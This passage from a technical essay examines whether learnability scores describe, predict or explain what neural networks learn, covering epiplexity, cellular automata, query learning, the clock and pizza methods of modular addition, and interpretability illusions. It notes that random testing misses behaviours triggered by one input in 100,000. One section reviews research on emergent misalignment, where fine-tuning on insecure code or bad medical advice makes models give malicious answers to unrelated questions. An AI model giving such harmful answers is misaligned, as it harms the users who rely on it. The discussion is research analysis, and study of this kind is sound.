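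$$n - 2 - n\varepsilon \;<\; H \;\le\; n + c, \qquad S \;\le\; c + n\varepsilon$$

Here c is a constant, and ε is the largest advantage over guessing that an efficient test can have in distinguishing the string from coin tosses. For long keys, ε is negligible.

The entropy must be high because a program that encoded the string in far fewer than n bits would distinguish it from coin tosses. Epiplexity is bounded because a program that treats every bit as a coin toss describes the string in about n + c bits in total. The data takes up nearly n bits under any efficient program, so the best program can't be much longer than c.

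Suppose a 128-bit key generates a million bits. The Kolmogorov complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the generator, but the time-bounded entropy is close to a million bits and the epiplexity is close to zero. The low epiplexity is correct if the score is meant to measure how much an efficient student can learn from the data.

The score is a poor guide to the complexity of the rule that produced the data. As with coin tosses, agreement and the prequential code length make the rule look extremely complex, while the regret and the epiplexity make it look trivial.

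### Three cellular automata

Finzi and colleagues show the same ambiguity in an experiment with elementary cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, that changes in steps. A cell's new value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. These three cells have eight possible combinations of values, and a rule assigns a new value to each, so eight bits specify a rule and there are 256 rules.

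They ran three of these rules for 48 steps on random rows of 64 cells, then trained language models to predict the final row from the initial one. Each dataset had 100 million tokens, the units of data that a language model reads.

| Rule | A cell's new value | Training loss | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | NOT left | Soon reaches its minimum | Low | Low |
| 30 | Left XOR (centre OR right) | Doesn't fall | Maximal | Near zero |
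| 54 | Centre XOR (left OR right) | Keeps falling slowly | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because each step only shifts the row by one cell and swaps 0s and 1s. After 48 steps the swaps cancel out, so the model only has to copy each cell from 48 places to the left (wrapping around if the row forms a ring).

The formulas for rules 30 and 54 have the same length, and swapping "left" and "centre" turns one into the other. Formula length therefore can't explain why the models learned a lot about rule 54 and nothing about rule 30.

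The number of steps also matters. In a separate experiment, Finzi and colleagues ran rule 30 for only 8 steps, and a transformer learned to predict the result as well as theoretically possible. It did worse at recovering the initial row from the result. A program for 48 steps is hardly longer than one for 8, since only the number of repetitions changes, but the longer run was unlearnable in their other experiment.

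As with regret, we therefore need the remaining loss alongside epiplexity to tell a trivial behaviour like rule 15 from one the student can't learn, like rule 30. But even with both numbers, we can't tell rule 30 from coin tosses. A high remaining loss and low epiplexity show only that this student found no pattern within its budget.

### Random examples and chosen questions

A student usually trains on the teacher's answers to random inputs, but anyone who can run the teacher can choose the inputs, which can make learning much easier. Suppose a teacher receives a thousand yes/no properties and uses only a few of them. We can take two inputs with different answers and change half of the properties on which they differ, so that the first input matches the second on that half. The teacher's answer to the changed input shows which half contains a property that matters. Repeating this within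 that half finds one such property after about ten answers.

Servedio describes an algorithm that uses this kind of search to learn any rule that depends on k of n properties, in time polynomial in n and 2^k. With random examples from an arbitrary distribution, nobody knows a method faster than trying all roughly n^k sets of k properties.

Whether a learner can learn a finite automaton, a machine that checks strings letter by letter, may depend on whether it can choose its questions. Angluin (1987) showed in *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* that a learner can identify any finite automaton exactly by asking two types of question. It can ask whether the automaton accepts a particular string, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the learner receives a string on which that automaton fails.

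Two beginnings of a string lead to different states if adding the same ending to both produces a string in the language in only one case. So the learner tries endings, groups the beginnings it can't distinguish, and proposes an automaton with one state for each group. Every counterexample reveals at least one more state, so an automaton with m states needs at most m proposals.

The same task is probably infeasible in general from random examples alone. *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata* (Kearns and Valiant, 1994) proved that an efficient learner for finite automata could break well-known ciphers such as RSA. Anyone can encrypt a message with these ciphers, but decrypting it requires a secret. An eavesdropper can therefore encrypt as many random messages as she likes and use the pairs of messages and ciphertexts as examples of the decryption rule.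 If she could learn the rule from them, she could read other people's messages.

Kearns and Valiant simplify the decryption rule by including some of the intermediate calculations in the input, until finite automata of moderate size can compute it. Their result holds for any form of hypothesis the learner uses, including a neural network, and even if the learner only has to do slightly better than guessing. However, it concerns the hardest automata and input distributions, so it doesn't mean that a network will fail on a typical automaton.

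The score therefore depends partly on how the student gets its examples. If the student, or someone acting for it, chooses the questions, the definition of the learner should include the method for choosing them.

Some rules stay hard to learn even when the learner can ask about any input. Pseudorandom functions are hard in this way by definition. Angluin and Kharitonov's *When Won't Membership Queries Help?* shows, under cryptographic assumptions, that the same is true of general Boolean formulas and of unions or intersections of several automata.

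Angluin's method also requires someone to say whether a proposed automaton is correct, which a teacher network can't do. Instead, we can compare the proposal with the teacher on random inputs. If they agree on 459 in a row, we can be 99 percent confident that they disagree on less than 1 percent of inputs. But we still wouldn't know what the teacher does on the inputs where they disagree.

### One input in 100,000

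Suppose a teacher has a special behaviour that appears on one input in 100,000. The probability that it appears at least once among 25,000 random queries, the number used in the experiments with photographs, is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-5})^{25{,}000} \approx 0.22$$

If a behaviour appears on only one input in 100,000, a student that lacks it can still agree with the teacher on 99.999 percent of inputs. A test on 10,000 random inputs would miss the behaviour about nine times out of ten. We would need about 300,000 random queries for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, and the student may need more than one example to learn it.

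Learning theorists deliberately allow such omissions. Servedio explains that a learner is allowed a small error because ruling out rare "corner cases" might require seeing every possible input. Kearns and Valiant likewise say that a learner may ignore very unlikely examples, because they add almost nothing to its error. This makes sense for prediction, but less sense for measuring everything a teacher has learned.

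The teacher's rule can be long even if the score is good. A clause that applies only when 17 particular properties are all present affects one uniformly random input in 131,072. The rule could contain many such clauses, each adding 17 or more symbols while barely changing the score. Servedio notes that a learner can leave out the long clauses of certain formulas when inputs are uniformly random, and that the best known algorithms are much faster on such inputs than for arbitrary input distributions.

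The input distribution can also change how hard the whole rule is to learn. One example is parity over 15 hidden positions. If every bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, no single bit helps to predict the answer. If each bit is 1 only 5 percent of the time, the answer is "even" in 61 percent of cases when a given hidden position contains 0, but in only 39 percent when it contains 1. For a position outside the hidden set, the figure is 60 percent either way. Gradient descent can use this difference to find which positions matter, although the rule is the same.

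A learnability score should therefore come with a description of the input distribution. It also helps to report separate scores for different regions of the inputs, such as common and rare categories or short and long texts. The overall score is the average of these, weighted by each region's share of the inputs, so it can hide a failure in a rare region. For example, if the score is 98 percent on ordinary inputs and 2 percent on the one input in 100,000 that triggers the special behaviour, the overall score is 97.999 percent. We can estimate the score for a rare region by deliberately choosing test inputs from it. A thousand such inputs give a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

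Choosing more *training* inputs from a rare region changes what the score measures. If the student trains on the usual mixture of inputs, its score in that region shows whether it learns the special behaviour from that mixture. If 5,000 of its 25,000 examples come from the region, the score shows how easily it learns the behaviour from plenty of examples. Reporting both scores would be useful, because a behaviour can be easy to learn but too rare for a student to encounter.

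All of this requires some idea of which inputs to query. Suppose a teacher answers "no" to every string of 30 bits except one. Each "no" rules out only the string we asked about, so any method that uses only the teacher's answers needs about 537 million queries on average to find the exception.

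## Does the score explain why a network behaves as it does?

People can use a learnability score to describe, predict or explain how networks behave. They might describe a behaviour by saying that a particular learner acquires it from few examples. They might predict that, when the training data fits several rules, new networks will tend to adopt the one that scores as easiest. The boldest claim is the explanation that a network behaves as it does because the behaviour is easy to learn.

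The score is enough to describe what a network has learned. Testing whether it predicts behavior requires networks that weren't used to compute it. Showing that it explains behavior requires stronger evidence, because a cue that predicts the labels well may be both quick to learn and commonly used by networks, even if being easy to learn doesn't itself cause networks to use it. To test whether ease of learning has its own effect, we would have to make a rule harder to learn without changing how well it fits the data, and then check whether networks use it less often.

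### An explanation that can't be wrong

Suppose every "yes" in the training data is a red square and every "no" is a blue circle, so the rules "red" and "square" fit equally well. If the trained network labels a red circle "yes", it is using colour. Saying that colour was easier to learn explains this only if we have evidence besides the network having learned colour in this run. Had it labelled the red circle "no", we would have said just as confidently that shape was easier.

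We can avoid this problem by measuring ease on separate networks and data from those whose behaviour we want to explain. We can train some fresh networks on data where only colour predicts the answer and others on data where only shape does, then use the two scores to predict what further networks will do when both cues are present.

A version of this test that could fail might go as follows:

1. Choose twenty pairs of rules. The two rules in a pair agree on all the training inputs and disagree on some others.
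2. Score each rule separately, using several architectures, including some that won't appear in step 4.
3. Write down which rule in each pair is easier.
4. Train new networks on the ambiguous data and see which rule they follow where the two disagree.

If ease were irrelevant, the easier rule should win about ten of the twenty pairs, and it would win fifteen or more only about 2 percent of the time. In some pairs, the easier rule should also be the more complex one by a rival measure, such as formula length, because otherwise a good result would support both measures.

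Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik's explanation of word meanings avoids circularity at first, because they measure ease of learning on networks and not on the vocabulary they want to explain. They report similar patterns for colour terms and for some verbs like "believe". But they also suggest inferring the human learner's inductive bias from the meanings that languages favour. If we infer the bias from a set of words and then use it to explain those same words, the explanation is circular, as it was for the red square. One could avoid this by inferring the bias from colour words, say, and using it to predict words for family relations.

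### Three cues in one picture

Marty and colleagues come close to running such a test with their coloured digits, because they took the scores from some networks and predicted the switching points of others. The prediction could have failed, because a network that already gets most answers right from colour has little loss left to push it towards shape. It might have kept using colour long after the predicted point.

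Their account also predicts what should move the switching point. The images come from two environments. In one, digits of 5 or more are red and smaller ones green, and in the other the colours are reversed. If 80 percent of the images come from the first environment, colour gives the right answer 80 percent of the time and leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label. If 98 percent do, it leaves only 0.14 bits. Suppose shape costs 1,000 bits more to learn than colour and then leaves no uncertainty. Networks should switch to shape after

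$$\frac{1000}{0.72} \approx 1{,}400 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{1000}{0.14} \approx 7{,}100$$

labels respectively. A better shortcut should hold networks for longer, and the observed switching points moved in this way.

In another set of experiments, shape was the simpler cue. Marty and colleagues made the two environments equally common, so that colour alone did not predict the label, and flipped 15 percent of the labels, so that shape was right only 85 percent of the time. They also drew a pattern of black and white pixels down the right edge of each image. Each environment had its own set of patterns, fifty in the main example. A network that memorises all hundred patterns can identify an image's environment and use it with the colour to get every label right.

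As predicted, networks relied on shape when they had a moderate amount of data and on the patterns when they had a lot. The extra data made them less robust, because a network that relies on memorised patterns will fail in an environment with new ones. Marty and colleagues conclude that limiting the training data can sometimes protect a network from learning an unreliable cue.

By changing the size of the bank, Marty and colleagues could vary how hard the cue was to learn without changing how useful it was. A larger bank gives a network more to memorise, but once memorised, the patterns reveal the environment just as reliably. According to the theory, networks should switch later when the bank is larger, and the measured switching points tracked the predicted ones. This is fairly good evidence that ease of learning influences what these networks adopt and doesn't just predict it.

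The networks that supplied the scores had the same small architecture and training recipe as the networks whose behaviour the scores predicted. The result therefore links a network's preferences to how quickly networks of the same kind learn, and doesn't show whether a transformer's scores would have worked as well. The theory also assumes that a network uses one cue at a time, while the real networks switched gradually and used a mixture of cues around the switching point. In ordinary data, where many cues overlap and each predicts a little, it may be hard even to decide which cues to score.

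### Why does bad medical advice spread?

Researchers have also used ease of learning to explain a worrying behaviour of language models. Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model (training it further) on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure computer code, can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues, 2026) reports it under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning, where a model trains on rewards instead of example answers.

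If the training examples are all bad medical advice, at least two behaviours fit them: "give harmful answers about medicine" and "give harmful answers". Models often move towards the broad one, which is odd because it seems a much bigger change. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) argues that the broad behaviour is easier to induce, according to the summary in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026).

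We can't use the fact that ordinary fine-tuning produces the broad behaviour as evidence that this behaviour is easier to learn, because that fact is what we are trying to explain. A learnability score could provide separate evidence. We could take one teacher that gives harmful answers on every subject and another that does so only on medicine, train fresh students on each, and count the examples they need. The two teachers behave identically on medical questions, so the comparison has to use questions from many subjects. If students needed no more examples to learn the narrow teacher than the broad one, that would count against the explanation. The students should come from several base models, since a student that shares its teacher's base can pick up behaviours that others can't.

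Li and colleagues offer a rival account, in which the behaviour is less broad than it appears. Before fine-tuning, they ran each model on the fine-tuning prompts and on 822 other prompts from a public chat collection. They measured how far the model's internal activity on each of the 822 was from its average activity on the fine-tuning prompts. After fine-tuning, another language model rated the answers to the 822 prompts for evil from 0 to 100. Answers tended to be less evil when the prompt was further from the fine-tuning data. The rank correlation between distance and evil rating averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models without fine-tuning.

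This predictor uses only the model as it was before fine-tuning, so it isn't circular. But the reported correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the ratings. Li and colleagues averaged the ratings over groups of up to 20 prompts at similar distances, which removes much of the variation between individual prompts, and they show the layer where the correlation was strongest. Distance also fails to predict finer differences. When they added a few random tokens to the end of a question, the ratings changed a lot, but distance had almost no correlation with the changes (−0.06 to −0.12).

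They also argue against the popular idea that the model has taken on an evil persona. When they instructed models to be evil, distance no longer predicted the ratings, with an average correlation of −0.08. But the correlation varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Fine-tuning Olmo gave almost the same value, −0.65, so the contrast between fine-tuning a model and instructing it to be evil holds for only some models.

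The two accounts may be more compatible than they look. If a model represents questions about medicine and questions about money in similar ways, a change that affects its answers about medicine will tend to affect its answers about money too. To confine a behaviour to medicine, the model would have to treat similar questions differently, which would make the narrow behaviour harder to learn. The behaviour would also weaken on questions that the model represents less like the medical ones, so the model would not quite have learned the general rule "give harmful answers".

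In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules to steer a model into a narrower solution. They found no strong runs that stayed better aligned on other questions while fitting the training data equally well. This fits the ease explanation, since one would expect it if the narrow solution is hard to reach, but failing to find such runs is weak evidence.

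The length and format of the examples can distort a measure of how easily a model learns a behaviour. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once. This speed came largely from a difference in the length of the responses, though it could easily be mistaken for evidence that good behaviour is much easier to learn than bad. When the lengths were equalised, the models could switch repeatedly between misaligned and realigned. When Li and colleagues rewrote their datasets in another form with the same content, for example medical advice as computer code, misalignment fell by 52.5 percent on average. A score for "giving harmful advice" may therefore partly measure how easily a model learns the form of the examples.

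### The same sums by different routes

Even a successful explanation of which behaviour a network learns would leave out how the network produces it. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, for example, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on addition that wraps around, as hours do on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. They used 59 numbers instead of 12, so the whole behaviour is a table of 59² = 3,481 sums. Many networks learned to answer perfectly, but they didn't all compute the answers in the same way.

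In the "clock" method, the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. With twelve numbers, 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. The sum is 390 degrees, which is the same angle as 30 degrees, the position of 1.

In the "pizza" method, the network takes the midpoint between the two numbers, which lies inside the circle. The midpoint of 10 and 3 is in the direction of 15 degrees, half the angle of the answer. The midpoint of 2 and 11, which also add up to 1, lies on the same line through the centre, so the network can work out the answer from that line. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, although their answers are 8 and 10. With 59 numbers there are no exact opposites, but near-opposites still cause errors, which a network avoids by combining several circles with different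 spacings. When Zhong and colleagues left one such network with a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8 percent.

The network's raw output for each candidate answer c shows the difference. If a and b are the two numbers and w sets the spacing on the circle, the methods give

$$Q_{\text{clock}} = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big), \qquad Q_{\text{pizza}} = \Big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\,\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

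The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides. It changes which answer comes out highest only if it is exactly zero.

If students train on the teacher's top answers, a perfect clock network and a perfect pizza network must get the same score, because students learn the same table from both. The scores can differ if students train on the full probabilities, because the pizza network is less confident about near-opposite numbers. But even full probabilities don't always distinguish networks that work differently. We could rescale the pizza network's outputs to cancel the extra factor, and they would then match the clock network's.

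A student also doesn't have to copy its teacher's method. Zhong and colleagues varied how far their networks could use attention, the mechanism by which a transformer decides which inputs to combine. Networks with full attention tended to learn the clock method, but they switched quite sharply to the pizza method when attention was weakened. A student with weak attention that trained on a clock network's answers would therefore probably learn the pizza method.

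The proposed reason for the switch is that networks use the method their layers can carry out more easily. The clock method has to multiply its inputs, which attention makes possible, while the pizza method needs only absolute values, which the other layers compute readily. This is plausible, but a score computed from inputs and outputs can't measure how easy a mechanism is to carry out. The networks' methods also vary well beyond these two. Only 34 percent of the one-layer networks that reached perfect accuracy arranged the numbers in clean circles, compared with 6 to 12 percent of those with two to four layers.

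### Scoring the parts instead

One response is to score the features inside the network, the patterns it detects on the way to an answer, instead of its whole behaviour. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (Fel, Béthune and colleagues, 2024) scores 10,000 features of the image network ResNet50. Each feature is a direction in the activity of the network's second-to-last layer.

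They asked how early in the network a simple probe can read the feature off. Let I_ℓ be how much a linear probe on layer ℓ reduces the uncertainty about the feature z, when the probe can use only weighted sums. The complexity of the feature is

$$K(z) = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} I_\ell$$

where n is the number of layers. If a feature has values of 0.9 at all of four layers, its complexity is 0.1. If the values are 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9, it is 0.75. Sky, sea and straight lines came out as simple, and ears, whiskers and insects' legs as complex.

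Complex features also tended to become readable later in training. The correlation was nearly 0.5, so depth in the network accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in when features become readable. At the end of training, complex features contributed less to the network's decisions than simple ones.

Fel and colleagues measured complexity and importance on the same network, so a link between the two doesn't show that the network relies on features because they are simple. Their results suggest that importance comes first. After one pass through the data, important features were no simpler than others. The preference for simple features appeared later in training, as the most important one percent of features became simpler. Fel and colleagues think that the network moves the features it relies on most into earlier layers, which would make those features simpler. But they extracted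 the features afresh after every pass, so the top one percent may have been a different set each time, with new, simple features displacing complex ones that never changed.

The score also depends on the assumption that every layer encodes information in the form best suited to a linear probe. A layer could hold all the information about a feature in a form that a linear probe can't fully decode until later layers transform it, and the feature would then look more complex than it is. Fel and colleagues say this assumption clearly fails early in training, just when the important features seem to be getting simpler.

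### A simpler copy can mislead

A student that agrees with its teacher may not have learned the teacher's rule. In the example with red squares and blue circles, a teacher that classifies by colour and a student that classifies by shape agree on every familiar object but disagree on a red circle. High agreement shows only that some rule that gives the same answers on these inputs is easy to learn.

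Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) studied a related problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*. They made their simplified copies by replacing part of a trained transformer with a cruder version, not by training students. Researchers often make such replacements so that a network is easier to understand. The transformer had learned to close brackets correctly in strings with twenty kinds of bracket, nested up to ten deep.

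The network compares lists of 32 numbers to determine which earlier bracket to attend to. Friedman and colleagues kept only the four combinations of these numbers that vary most. On strings with familiar arrangements of brackets, the reduced network made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the reduced network's predictions differed considerably from it, so the discarded detail was needed there.

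Studying only a copy can also lead someone to overestimate the original network. Another copy could attend to only one bracket at a time instead of spreading its attention. It stayed faithful to the original on new arrangements, but on strings nested more deeply than in training it did slightly better than the original, which got about 75 percent right.

A similar gap appeared in larger transformers that completed computer code. The networks had trained on Java, and simplified copies matched them less well on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. In the worst case, when a network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code, simplifying one attention component cut agreement to 75 percent on Java and 61 percent on an unfamiliar language. There was no visible gap on more deeply nested Java. These networks are still small and were simplified one component at a time, so the size of the problem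 in current language models is uncertain.

For a learnability score, the obvious precaution is to test students on inputs that differ in kind from the training inputs, as well as on more of the same. This addresses the problem of a student that sees plenty of examples but learns the wrong rule from them. Rare behaviours are a separate problem, because a student may never see an example of them.

### Easy to learn, easy to understand?

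People may not be able to understand the behaviours that networks learn easily, but there is some evidence that people and networks find similar things easy to learn. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik cite several studies, including one by Jacob Feldman from 2000, in which people, like networks, learned categories more easily when the categories had short logical formulas. Some of the meanings that were easy for networks, though not all, were also easy for the adults who learned "gleeb".

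Understanding a rule takes more than learning to give the right answers. It also involves being able to state the rule or say what would change its answer. Gradient descent can hardly learn parity over hidden positions, yet the rule takes one sentence to explain. A network can easily learn a weighted vote of a thousand yes/no properties if it has enough examples, because every property helps a little, but few people could take in the thousand weights.

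The experiments in this section suggest that the link is weak for real networks too. Whiskers and insects' legs were among the most complex features in ResNet50, yet people can easily recognise and name them. This evidence is informal, because Fel and colleagues selected and named the 30 groups of features they examined. Networks with weak attention readily adopt the pizza method, which Zhong and colleagues describe as less intuitive than the clock method.

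A direct test would have people study the answers of trained networks with a range of learnability scores, then predict each network's answers to new inputs and explain their predictions. The inputs should be unfamiliar, because prior knowledge, such as knowing what whiskers are, would help people for reasons unrelated to the network's rule. If people did better at both tasks on networks with good scores, the score would be some guide to what we can understand. If they predicted well but explained badly, it would be a guide only to what we can learn.
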